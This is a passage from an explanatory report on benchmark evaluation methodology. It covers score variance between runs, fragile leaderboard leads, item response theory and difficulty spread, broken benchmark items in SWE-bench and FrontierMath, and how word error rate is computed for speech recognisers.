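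Each setup's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, for example, scored between 28.8% and 32.4%. A developer who tested it once, made a change that had no effect, and tested it again could have reported a 3-point improvement. The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. With that standard deviation, two runs of the same agent will differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time.

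Setting the temperature to 0, which should make a model always pick the most likely token (a word or part of a word), did not make the scores any steadier. Rounding in the hardware and the way servers group requests still cause small differences, and these grow. In one case, two runs at temperature 0 were identical for the first 93 tokens. In one run, the model then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the problem. The lower temperature also cut DeepSWE-preview's average score with nano-agent from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller had already advised against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because it changes the model's behaviour.

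The remedy is to run each agent several times. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of runs as 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ)², where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the lead to detect. Their results for the lowest, median and highest variation they observed are:

| True lead | Runs per agent, σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
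| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Their models were all open, but tests of newer agents show similar variation. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark for building web applications, reports a gap of 0.001 between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, though each model's score varies by about 0.025 between runs. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on speeding up programs, the same agents came first, second and last in all three rounds, but several in between swapped places. In *AgentLens* (2026), one agent attempted 32 test cases five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16, so most of the noise comes from tasks at the edge of its ability.

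More runs can't replace more tasks, though. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, write the variance of an average score as

Variance = (τ² + σ²/N) / M

In this formula, M is the number of tasks, N is the number of attempts at each task, τ² is the variance in success rates between tasks, and σ² is the average variance of a single attempt at a given task. More attempts at each task reduce only the σ² term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating the 400 attempts as separate tasks gave 2.5 points.

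The table of runs above therefore applies only to the benchmark's 500 problems, not to similar ones. Wang criticizes benchmark makers who report the spread between runs as their only measure of uncertainty, because that spread omits the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

Repeated runs are still worthwhile because, in a paired comparison, variation in a model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that a difference has to be 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison and 8 points in a paired one. Averaging over many answers to each problem reduces the required difference to between 2 and 4 points. The standard error of 1.6 points in the 500-item example already includes both kinds of noise, since each system answered each item once. Repeating the test could narrow the interval enough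 to show whether A is ahead.

### Whether the lead holds across tasks

A system can have a better average than another because of large leads on a few tasks. Oh (2026) argues in *Position* that calling a model "state of the art" implies more than a better average, and proposes three checks. Suppose system A has a better average than system B, and let δ be A's lead over B on one task.

- The *effect size* is the mean of δ divided by its standard deviation across tasks. A passes if it is above 0.2.
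- The *win rate* is the share of tasks on which δ is positive. A passes if it is above 0.6.
- The *breakdown point* is the smallest share of tasks whose removal would erase A's lead. A passes if it is above 0.2.

Oh calls a comparison fragile if it fails any of three checks, which measure effect size, win rate and breakdown point. Suppose system A beats system B by 12 points on one task and loses by 1 point on each of nine others. A leads by 0.3 points on average but fails every check, with an effect size below 0.1, a win rate of 10% and a breakdown point of 10%. A system that led by about 0.3 points on every task would have the same average lead and pass all three.

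Oh applied the checks to ten public leaderboards, comparing every pair among the top 20 models (14 on the two time-series forecasting leaderboards). The table gives the percentage of pairs that failed. The last column shows the results with the win-rate cut-off relaxed to 0.5.

| Leaderboard | Tasks | Effect size | Win rate | Breakdown point | Any check | Any, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
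| HELM MMLU (general knowledge) | 57 | 23 | 34 | 35 | 39 | 35 |
| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 22 | 39 | 36 | 44 | 36 |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 30 | 35 | 32 | 46 | 46 |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 26 | 21 | 41 | 42 | 41 |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 22 | 34 | 47 | 54 | 48 |
| TabArena, two classes | 30 | 28 | 38 | 59 | 61 | 59 |
| TabArena, several classes | 8 | 44 | 42 | 52 | 59 | 59 |
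| TabArena, numerical prediction | 13 | 3 | 47 | 55 | 58 | 55 |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error | 72 | 29 | 46 | 57 | 62 | 57 |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | 72 | 55 | 60 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

About 52% of the 1,702 pairs were fragile. The ten leaderboards overlap, since three are parts of TabArena, a benchmark for tabular data, and two score the same forecasting results with different metrics. On the four that test language, speech and vision-language models, fewer than half the pairs were fragile. But fragile pairs are more common near the top of a leaderboard, where buyers usually look. On HELM MMLU, 53% of pairs among the top 10 models were fragile, compared with 20% among the top 60.

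Using more tasks did not make fewer pairs fragile. When Oh used only 7 of the 57 subjects in HELM MMLU, 30% of pairs were fragile, compared with 39% when Oh used all 57. Oh suggests that tasks in one benchmark often share sources and design, so additional tasks provide little independent evidence. That may be true, but this result doesn't show it, because the effect size and the win rate measure how A's lead varies from task to task. More tasks make the estimates of both more precise, not larger. With only seven subjects, chance can also make a lead look large compared with its variation, which may be why fewer pairs were fragile.

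The checks measure something different from statistical significance, and a buyer needs both. On HELM MMLU, 75% of pairs differed significantly on a standard test and 39% were fragile, so at least 14% were both. On the speech leaderboard, 54% of pairs passed all three checks, but only 9% differed significantly, because eight sets of recordings are too few to establish most differences.

Oh defends the cut-offs as lenient. Earlier researchers recommended a win rate of 0.75 for calling one method better, and an effect size of 0.2 is the conventional minimum for a small effect. A breakdown point of 0.2 is a conventional limit in robust statistics, the study of methods that tolerate bad data. Oh also argues that the checks detect different weaknesses, and that relaxing any one of them changes the total little. The main text puts the fragile share above 50% on all ten leaderboards even under the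 most lenient single cut-off. The appendix contradicts this, with shares as low as 35% under the relaxed win rate.

The breakdown point is also stricter than it looks, because the calculation removes A's best tasks first. If A's leads follow a bell curve, a breakdown point of 0.2 corresponds to an effect size of about 0.35, while a win rate of 0.6 corresponds to an effect size of about 0.25. The three checks therefore partly measure the same thing at different levels of strictness, which helps explain why the breakdown point has the most failures on eight of the ten leaderboards. The 52% figure depends heavily on the breakdown point check, which a buyer who doesn't mind an uneven lead could reasonably ignore.

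Some buyers may not need the checks. Oh accepts that average scores help people find good models, and objects only to using them as proof that one model is generally better. If a buyer's work resembles the whole benchmark, the leading model is still the better choice on average, even if its lead is fragile. But someone who wants a chemistry tutor should look at the scores on chemistry questions, because the model with the best average may be weak there.

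### When a clear lead is too small to justify switching

A large enough test can detect a lead that is too small to matter. Suppose A and B disagree as often as in the 500-item example, but the test has 50,000 items and A leads by 0.4 points. The 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.7, so A is almost certainly better.

Now suppose a hospital already uses B to process 100,000 transcripts a year. Switching to A would cost $20,000, the hospital would keep A for two years, and each additional correct transcript would save a $5 check. The switch pays for itself only if A's lead is at least 2 points. A lead of 0.4 points would save $4,000. Since the whole interval is below 2 points, the hospital should keep B. The interval from the 500-item test, −0.2 to 6.2, includes 2, so that test can't settle the question and the hospital needs more items. (All these figures are constructed.)

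If A and B cost the same, a hospital that has neither system yet should choose A after the 500-item test, even though the interval includes zero. A is still the better guess, and waiting for significance would only delay the choice.

Switching also changes which cases go wrong. In the 500-item example, replacing B with A fixes 40 items but breaks 25 that B got right. Milletarì and Kundu found the same pattern with a much larger improvement. Additional training raised a model's average success rate on 104 banking support tasks from 47.9% to 62.4%, but its success rate fell on 28 of them. Only 46 of the 97 changes on single tasks were statistically clear, so many could be chance. Still, staff who have learned where B fails would have to learn where A fails, and the hospital should consider that when deciding whether to switch.

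### Why the winner may still be unfit to use

The hospital can't tell from a ranking whether either system is good enough. System A wins the 500-item comparison but still gets 100 items wrong. Similarly, a model may have a lower attack success rate than its rival (fewer attempts to draw out forbidden behaviour succeed) and still produce such behaviour too often to be safe.

Measurement errors that cancel in a comparison matter again when the hospital decides whether to deploy the winner. In the example with the faulty answer key, the lead was wrong by only 0.3 points, but the scores were wrong by about 8. Before deploying A, the hospital has to measure how frequent and serious A's errors are on its own transcripts, at the operating threshold it will use, and decide whether it can accept them.

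## Judging how hard a benchmark is

A researcher deciding whether to keep running a benchmark needs to know how hard its items are, but the average score doesn't measure that. An average of 60% can come from strong systems on a hard test or weak systems on an easy one. The average also doesn't show how difficulty varies within the test, since a benchmark of moderately hard items can have the same average as one that mixes trivial items with nearly impossible ones.

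### Separating ability from difficulty

*Item response theory*, which comes from research on exams, is a statistical model that estimates each system's ability and each item's difficulty together. In its simplest version, the chance that a system gets an item right is

P = σ(ability − difficulty)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. A system whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance. One unit above gives 73%, three units above gives 95%, and three units below gives 5%. Only the differences matter. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would change no prediction, so a difficulty of 0 means nothing outside the set of systems and items in the fit.

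In a constructed example, every item on one benchmark has a difficulty of 0. On a second, half the items have a difficulty of −3 and half have +3.

| System's ability | Score with all items at 0 | Score with half at −3 and half at +3 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 45% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 55% |
| 3 | 95% | 75% |
| 4 | 98% | 87% |

Both benchmarks have an average difficulty of 0, and a system of ability 0 scores 50% on each. But the first is harder for weaker systems and the second is harder for stronger ones, so neither is harder for every system. They also differ in which improvements they detect well. Improving a system's ability from 0 to 1 adds 23 points to its score on the first benchmark and only 5 on the second. Improving it from 3 to 4 adds 3 points on the first and 12 on the second.

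Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, object to using an item's failure rate as its difficulty in place of a model's estimate, because the failure rate doesn't account for how capable the failing systems are. For example, a 50% failure rate could come from systems of ability 2 attempting items of difficulty 2 or from systems of ability −2 attempting items of difficulty −2. The objection is strongest when different systems have attempted different items. If every system makes the same number of attempts at every item, the one-parameter model uses only each item's total number of successes. Apart from any correction for guessing, it then ranks the items in the same order as their failure rates do and changes only the distances between them.

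With a second parameter, *discrimination*, the estimates also depend on which systems fail an item. The formula becomes P = σ(a × (ability − difficulty)), where a is the item's discrimination. A system one unit above the item's difficulty has an 88% chance of solving it if a is 2, but only a 62% chance if a is 0.5. If weak systems solve an item about as often as strong ones do, its estimated discrimination is close to zero, and it adds little to the estimate of any system's ability.

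The model also handles missing results. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) describes 820 reasoning problems from Meta and scores them with a two-parameter model. Technical faults left 2.3% of GPT-5.4's attempts at its highest reasoning setting without a usable answer. Counting those attempts as failures put the highest setting's average below that of the next setting down, but the ability estimate, which leaves them out, put the highest setting above. Leaving them out is right for someone who wants to know how well GPT-5.4 reasons, but a customer who would run into the same faults should count them as failures.

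### How 25 benchmarks spread their difficulty

Sun and colleagues fitted the one-parameter model to 25 popular benchmarks covering subjects from mathematics and coding to medicine. For most benchmarks, they had 12 language models attempt each item up to 32 times. These models ranged from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, because fitting requires results from both weak and strong systems. For benchmarks that test agents, they used published results from 15 to 66 models. They then rescaled each benchmark's item difficulties to run from 0 to 1 and computed two numbers.

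The *mismatch distance* is how far the items would have to move along the scale, on average, to match a target distribution. The researchers used an even spread as the target. With the items ordered from easiest to hardest, the mismatch distance is then the average distance between each item and the evenly spaced position of the same rank. The *largest gap* is the longest stretch of the scale that contains no item.

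Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a mismatch of 0.10 or more:

| Benchmark | Subject | Items | Mismatch | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | Science | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 |
| MBPP+ | Programming | 378 | 0.163 | 0.049 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 541 | 0.159 | 0.046 |
| MedQA | Medicine | 1,273 | 0.157 | 0.042 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
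| MMLU-Pro | Biology | 717 | 0.125 | 0.045 |
| Minerva-Math | Mathematics | 272 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| MMLU-Pro | Physics | 1,299 | 0.121 | 0.035 |
| MMLU-Pro | Chemistry | 1,132 | 0.114 | 0.072 |

A benchmark can have a large mismatch without being too easy or too hard. On a scale from −3 to +3, both benchmarks in the constructed example are 0.25 away from an even spread, one because all its items are in the middle and the other because they are all at the ends. The figures also can't show which of two benchmarks is harder, because each benchmark has its own scale. An item at 0.7 on ScienceQA may be easier than one at 0.1 on a mathematics olympiad. Comparing difficulty across benchmarks requires systems that have been tested on both. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method to put many benchmarks on one scale.

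Sun and colleagues prove that the mismatch limits how far a benchmark can distort a comparison. If one model's lead over another changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, its lead on the benchmark differs from its lead on the target distribution by at most L times the mismatch. If L is 50 percentage points, the limit for MATH-500 is 0.164 × 50, or 8.2 points. A model that would lead by more than that on evenly spread items must also lead on MATH-500, while a smaller lead could in principle reverse. Leaderboards don't publish L, so using the guarantee requires results for each item.

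A reversal also requires one system to be better on easy items and the other on hard ones. This can't happen under the one-parameter model, because a system with more ability has a better chance on every item. If that model fitted the data perfectly, a mismatch could shrink or widen a lead but never reverse it. Real systems don't fit it perfectly, but the mismatch figures don't show how often they depart from it by enough to change a ranking.

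An even spread of item difficulty is also provably the safest target for someone who doesn't know where systems differ or which items matter. Suppose system A leads system B by an average of 5 points across the whole difficulty scale, but nobody knows where on the scale the lead lies. An even spread will always give a lead of 5 points. Any other distribution could give less, because the lead might lie where the test has few items.

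Most users know more than that, and Sun and colleagues offer the even spread only as a default. A school that wants a tutor for basic arithmetic should test mostly easy items, even though this would produce a large mismatch with the even spread. Whether a spread is even also depends on the scale. The logistic scale stretches the differences between items that almost every system fails, and when difficulties are rescaled to between 0 and 1, one extreme item can push all the others together.

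The largest gap matters most to developers who use a benchmark to track training. If a model improves only at difficulties within a gap, no score changes, and repeating the test can't reveal the improvement. If the improvement covers a range wider than the largest gap, that range must include at least one item, so enough repeats will detect it. An improvement that falls entirely within a gap is a worst case, since training rarely improves a model in only one narrow band of difficulty.

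Eight benchmarks had a gap of 0.10 or more. Small benchmarks have large gaps by chance, so for comparison the last column gives the average largest gap when the same number of items is placed at random along the scale (calculated for this report).

| Benchmark | Items | Largest gap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC23 (mathematics) | 40 | 0.217 | 0.105 |
| AIME24 (mathematics) | 30 | 0.179 | 0.130 |
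| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 0.165 | 0.034 |
| AIME25 (mathematics) | 30 | 0.158 | 0.130 |
| SWE-bench-Mini (software agents) | 50 | 0.149 | 0.089 |
| BBH, 5 objects (logic) | 250 | 0.128 | 0.024 |
| AIME26 (mathematics) | 30 | 0.119 | 0.130 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (research agents) | 45 | 0.113 | 0.096 |

Benchmark size alone could explain the gap in AIME26 and most of the gap in AIME25 and CORE-Bench Hard. It can't explain the gaps in HumanEval and the logic test, which are about five times what chance would produce. Sun and colleagues correctly reply that a gap limits what a benchmark can detect whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. A 30-item test needs more items of any kind, while HumanEval needs items of a particular difficulty.

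To produce such questions, the researchers had a language model rewrite existing ones, estimated the difficulty of each new version from the answers of models of known ability, and kept the version closest to the middle of the gap. Adding three questions to each of eight benchmarks cut the combined length of their three largest gaps by 33% on average. Three questions of exactly the right difficulty would have cut it by 35%.

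### Choosing items to suit the system

Filling gaps makes a fixed test better for everyone, but most of its items still provide little information about any one system. An item's *Fisher information*, a² × P × (1 − P), measures how much it contributes to an ability estimate. For an item with a discrimination of 1, this is 0.25 when ability equals difficulty and 0.045 when they are three units apart. In the constructed example, measuring a system of ability 0 to a given precision therefore takes five to six times as many items on the second benchmark as on the first.

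In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) use this to adapt the test to each system, as some computerized exams do for students. They fitted a two-parameter model to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks. Their method then gives a new language model one item, estimates its ability, picks the unused item with the most information at that ability, and repeats. A wrong answer usually leads to an easier item and a right answer to a harder one.

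They tested the method on six other language models at many points during training. In the table, *rank distance* is the gap between a model's predicted and actual rank on a second benchmark of the same skill. *Variation* is how much the score jumped between successive points in training, relative to its overall change. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Rank distance, 50 items | Rank distance, 500 items | Variation, 50 items | Variation, 500 items |
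|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, scored by accuracy | 15.2 | 9.1 | 19.1 | 10.2 |
| Random items, scored by estimated ability | 11.1 | 8.4 | 15.7 | 10.9 |
| Chosen items, scored by estimated ability | 8.8 | 8.3 | 6.5 | 4.9 |

Scoring by ability accounts for most of the improvement in rank distance, and choosing the items accounts for most of the reduction in variation. With 500 items, the improvement in rank distance is small, so the method is most useful when testing is expensive.

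It can also keep a benchmark useful for longer. During the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, fluctuated around the same level, but its estimated ability kept rising because the method had switched to harder items.

The extension gives the same maximum difficulty to every item that none of the 102 models solved, so it can't choose sensibly among those items when it tests a stronger model. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting regularly with newer models. Adaptive testing also gives different systems different items, so it loses the item-by-item differences that make a comparison of two systems precise.

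### When the best systems get almost the same score

A researcher who has only a leaderboard can't estimate item difficulties, but can check whether the leading scores are too close to separate. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* proposes a *saturation index* for this purpose:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. Values of 0.7 or more count as high saturation, and values of 0.9 or more as very high. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 had at least high saturation, and 14 of those had very high saturation.

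The saturation categories depend heavily on how the formula counts test items. To stop the largest benchmarks from dominating, the researchers calculate the standard error as if a test had only the square root of its actual number of items. Suppose the best system scores 90% on a 500-item test and the fifth scores 87%. The formula treats the test as having about 22 items, which gives a standard error of 9.5 points and an index of 0.91, or very high saturation. With all 500 items, the standard error would be 2.0 points and the index 0.11, or low saturation.

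When the researchers repeated the analysis with the full number of items, the benchmarks stayed in roughly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same category. The index is therefore better for finding the most saturated benchmarks in a collection than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

Larger benchmarks also had lower saturation. The researchers recommend larger tests partly for this reason, but some of the association follows from the formula, because more items mean a smaller standard error. They also found no benefit from keeping test items private, but only four of the 60 benchmarks kept theirs private, too few to rule out a benefit.

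The index can be high even when top scores bunch together well below the maximum possible score, which the paper calls *stagnation*. It uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish stagnation from saturation, and a high index doesn't show that systems have mastered the task. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the index to different kinds of tasks. The mathematics benchmarks with a high index had nearly perfect top scores. All but one of the writing benchmarks also had a high index, but most of their top scores were well below the maximum. Majumdar attributes this to the lack of a single correct answer in writing, though noisy grading could produce the same pattern.

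A benchmark isn't necessarily saturated when systems reach human-level scores, because it can still separate a system that matches people from one that is clearly better. When scores are near a sound ceiling, saturation is good news because it means the systems can do the task.

Even then, the systems' solutions may contain useful information. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) took items that the three best models of one half-year had all solved, and had a language model compare pairs of later models' correct solutions. The researchers used these judgements to predict each later model's ability on harder items. The squared error was about a fifth of that from assuming that every new model had the average ability of the older ones, but this baseline is easy to beat when models are improving quickly. The method still failed to beat it in four of the ten periods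 tested in mathematics and science, and judge models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models.

### Broken items look like hard ones

If an item's answer key is wrong, good systems fail the item, and the one-parameter model gives it a high difficulty. These failures look the same as failures on a truly hard item.

Scores on a benchmark can rise slowly because the remaining problems are flawed, not only because they are hard. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In February 2026, OpenAI, which had produced the set, published an audit titled *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

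In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function called get_annotation, which the problem description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. One problem's description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

About 82 of the problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If these were impossible to solve and the rest were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, only 3 points above the best system.

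But some models solved problems that should have been almost impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, and in its written reasoning on one, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the problem description left out. It had apparently learned this from public material on a later version of the software. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions.

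Estimating discrimination catches some broken items. Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.75 mislabeled questions among 100 random questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 0.01 among 100 that their method chose. But if no system solves an item, its discrimination can't be estimated. And if only the newest and most capable models have memorized a broken item's answer, the item will appear hard and highly discriminating.

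Faulty tests can also make items look too easy. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests were so incomplete that a partial fix could pass. Human reviewers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, and a review by AI agents found it in 4.1%. The best score had reached 80.3%, so the top model must have passed at least about a third of the broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one.

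The first audit covered only problems that a strong model often failed, so it can't show how many of the other 362 have tests that are too lenient. A researcher who checks only the hardest-looking items will find unfairly hard ones but miss any that are unfairly easy.

FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI, had similar trouble even though expert mathematicians had vetted it. When Epoch AI published *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems. It assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious and concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably beyond the models of the time. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version in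 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

Models had solved 57% of the problems at least once by the time of the earlier analysis. If most of the errors were in the other 43%, they could explain why nearly all of those problems had looked too hard. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), scores rose across the board on the corrected version, but the rankings stayed similar. The errors had therefore distorted estimates of difficulty much more than comparisons between models.

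### Hard for models and hard for people

FrontierMath also has human-assigned difficulty labels. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate problems, and Tier 4 is research-level. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. In its earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that models solved more problems in the lower tiers, which is consistent with the labels.

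By June 2026, the tier labels no longer predicted a clear difference in the leading model's scores. Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. Tier 4 has only 43 problems, so the 95% interval for its score extends about 10 points either way, and the tier may still be somewhat harder for the model.

Even when people and models are placed on one ability scale, its difficulty estimates can mainly reflect what models find hard. Patel and colleagues gave people random sets of 20 GIM problems and let them use any tools, including AI. The average participant had an estimated ability of 0.13, near the middle of the models. The top 15 had 1.73, above every model working alone. The researchers treat this as a pilot, and picking the best 15 of nearly 200 people on so few problems favours those who were lucky with theirs. The difficulty estimates come almost entirely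 from models, which account for 52 of the 53 sets of results in the fit, so a problem that people find easy and models find hard counts as hard on this scale.

The right measure of difficulty depends on what the researcher wants to decide. Difficulty estimated from recent models' results is the right measure for deciding whether a benchmark can still distinguish between those models. Judging what success on the benchmark would mean for people's work requires a human measure, such as how long a skilled person takes to complete each task.

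## Measuring speech recognition for ranking and for use

Speech researchers mostly use word error rate. In an informal survey of 305 recent papers from Interspeech, a large speech conference, *Beyond Word Error Rate* found that 86.6% reported the metric and 180 relied on it alone. Word error rate works well for ranking recognisers, but the hospital example shows that it is a poor basis for deciding whether a transcript is safe to use.

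### How to compute word error rate

The calculation has four steps: normalise the text, align the two transcripts, count the errors and pool the counts.

*Text normalisation* removes differences that should not count as errors. The evaluator applies the same rules to the recogniser's output and to the *reference*, a human transcript of the speech. Typical rules for English convert everything to lower case, delete punctuation and fillers such as "um", write "zero" as "0", and use one spelling for each word.

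The choice of scoring rules can greatly change the error rate. In *OpenWER*, Kuhn and Zimmermann (2026) scored the same transcripts of recordings in 52 languages under three sets of rules. The mean error rate was 43.4% with JiWER, a popular scoring library, 39.6% with the rules published with Whisper, and 35.7% with their own rules. In one language, their rules gave a rate 41 percentage points lower than JiWER's.

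They consider the lower figures more reliable, partly because their tool ignores differences such as that between "set up" and "setup". But they didn't compare the figures with people's judgements, and a lower error rate isn't evidence of a better metric. Normalisation can also hide errors that matter to readers. In a small test on 1,000 English clips, Microsoft's recogniser and Whisper had similar word error rates (12.7% and 12.9%), but their punctuation error rates were 15.0% and 21.6%. A buyer should compare word error rates only if they were calculated using the same normalisation rules.

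The second step is to line up the words. Suppose a patient says "no chest pain since last night" and the recogniser writes "chest pain since the last nine". A comparison by position would find five of the six words wrong, because the missing first word shifts the next three. The best alignment has only three errors:

| Spoken | no | chest | pain | since | – | last | night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
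| Transcribed | – | chest | pain | since | the | last | nine |
| Error | deletion | | | | insertion | | substitution |

To find this alignment, the software fills in a grid. Let E(i, j) be the smallest number of errors between the first i spoken words and the first j transcribed words. Each cell depends on three of its neighbours:

E(i, j) = the smallest of
- E(i − 1, j) + 1, for a deletion
- E(i, j − 1) + 1, for an insertion
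- E(i − 1, j − 1), plus 1 if the two words differ, for a substitution

The grid starts with E(i, 0) = i and E(0, j) = j, and the last cell gives the total number of errors. Von Neumann and colleagues point out that several alignments can have the same smallest total, so the division into deletions, insertions and substitutions may not be exact even though the total is.

The third step is to count:

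Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions, and N is the number of words spoken. The example has a rate of 3/6, or 50%. Losing "no" reverses the patient's answer, but it counts the same as adding "the".

Word error rate can exceed 100% because the number of insertions has no limit. If a patient says "yes" and the recogniser writes "yes I guess so", there are three errors for one spoken word, a rate of 300%. Match error rate, an alternative, adds the insertions to the denominator, which gives 3/4, or 75%, and cannot exceed 100%. Von Neumann and colleagues object that this cap limits how many errors the metric can register. A recogniser that inserted 99 words after "yes" would score 99%, not much worse than one that inserted nine and scored 90%.

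The last step is to combine the results from all the utterances. The standard method adds up the errors and divides by the total number of words spoken. For example, if a recogniser makes one error in a two-word utterance and two errors in a 98-word one, the pooled error rate is 3/100, or 3%. Averaging the two utterances' rates, 50% and about 2%, gives about 26%.

Both figures are correct, but they suit different uses. The pooled rate is the share of errors per word, which suits an archive that wants to know how much text its staff will have to correct. The average by utterance suits a voice assistant better, because each command can succeed or fail whatever its length. Researchers face the same choice when they combine results across languages. Kuhn and Zimmermann report a mean of 25.3% for their tool in a test over 691,648 transcriptions, but 35.7% when they average across the 52 languages.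 The gap probably arises because the second figure gives a language with a few dozen clips as much weight as one with more than 30,000.

### Long recordings with several speakers

In a recorded consultation, the recogniser also has to identify who is speaking. It may label the voices "speaker 1" and "speaker 2", and the evaluator then has to decide which label to compare with the patient's words. Von Neumann and colleagues describe several ways to do this, and they can give very different results.

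One version of word error rate, cpWER, joins all of each speaker's words, tries every way of pairing the system's speaker labels with the real speakers, and keeps the pairing with the fewest errors. Another, ORC-WER, ignores the speaker labels and compares each spoken utterance with whichever part of the output gives the fewest errors overall.

Suppose a doctor speaks 600 words and a patient speaks 400. The recogniser gets every word right but attributes one of the patient's 50-word answers to the doctor. Under cpWER, the patient's transcript has 50 deletions and the doctor's has 50 insertions, so the error rate is 10%. Under ORC-WER, it is 0%. A hospital should use cpWER to evaluate transcripts for its records, since it matters who reported a symptom. For a searchable archive of calls, ORC-WER may be enough.

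In a long recording, the alignment with the fewest errors may match words that were minutes apart. Time-constrained versions of these metrics forbid matches between words further apart than a set limit. But a recogniser could then artificially improve its score by reporting a longer time span for a word, so that the word overlaps more possible matches. Von Neumann and colleagues therefore recommend using only the estimated midpoint of each transcribed word.

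### Why the rate suits a ranking

Once someone has made the reference transcripts, software can calculate the word error rate of any number of recognisers, and anyone who follows the same rules will get the same result. The rate is also hard to improve without recognising more words, because leaving out doubtful words adds deletions and writing several guesses adds insertions.

The Open ASR Leaderboard, run by the AI company Hugging Face, shows how much else a fair ranking requires. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leaderboard covered 86 recognisers from 26 organisations in March 2026. Developers who want to add a recogniser submit the evaluation code and their own results, and the maintainers run the code themselves before publishing anything. Every transcript goes through the same normalisation.

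The main ranking uses English clips of up to about 30 seconds from eight test sets, including audiobooks, meetings and company earnings calls. The leaderboard computes a rate for each test set and sorts the recognisers by the average. Every test set gets the same weight, even though one has 100 hours of speech and another has three. This keeps the largest set from dominating the ranking, but it means the average doesn't describe any particular mix of speech.

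The test recordings are public, so a developer could train on them. The maintainers watch for recognisers that do suspiciously well on one test set. They also include in each ranking at least one set whose licence forbids commercial use, which should keep it out of the training data of commercial products, but only if developers respect the licence.

The leaderboard's second metric is speed, measured as the length of the audio divided by the time taken to transcribe it. A speed of 100 means that an hour of audio takes 36 seconds. Separate rankings cover five other European languages and recordings longer than 30 seconds. The table compares six recognisers on short and long English recordings:

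| Recogniser | Word error rate, short | Speed, short | Word error rate, long | Speed, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | 5.42% | 525 | 9.73% | 418 |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | 5.63% | 418 | 11.2% | 16.1 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 5.83% | – | 7.32% | – |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 6.32% | 3,330 | 10.7% | 1,000 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 7.40% | 2,730 | 12.9% | 2,790 |
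| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 7.44% | 146 | 11.2% | 68.6 |

Reporting speed separately from accuracy lets each buyer decide how much accuracy to give up for speed. Parakeet TDT makes about one more error per hundred words than Cohere's recogniser on short clips, but is more than six times as fast. A company with millions of hours of old calls to transcribe might accept the extra errors, while a hospital that transcribes a few dozen consultations a day has little reason to.

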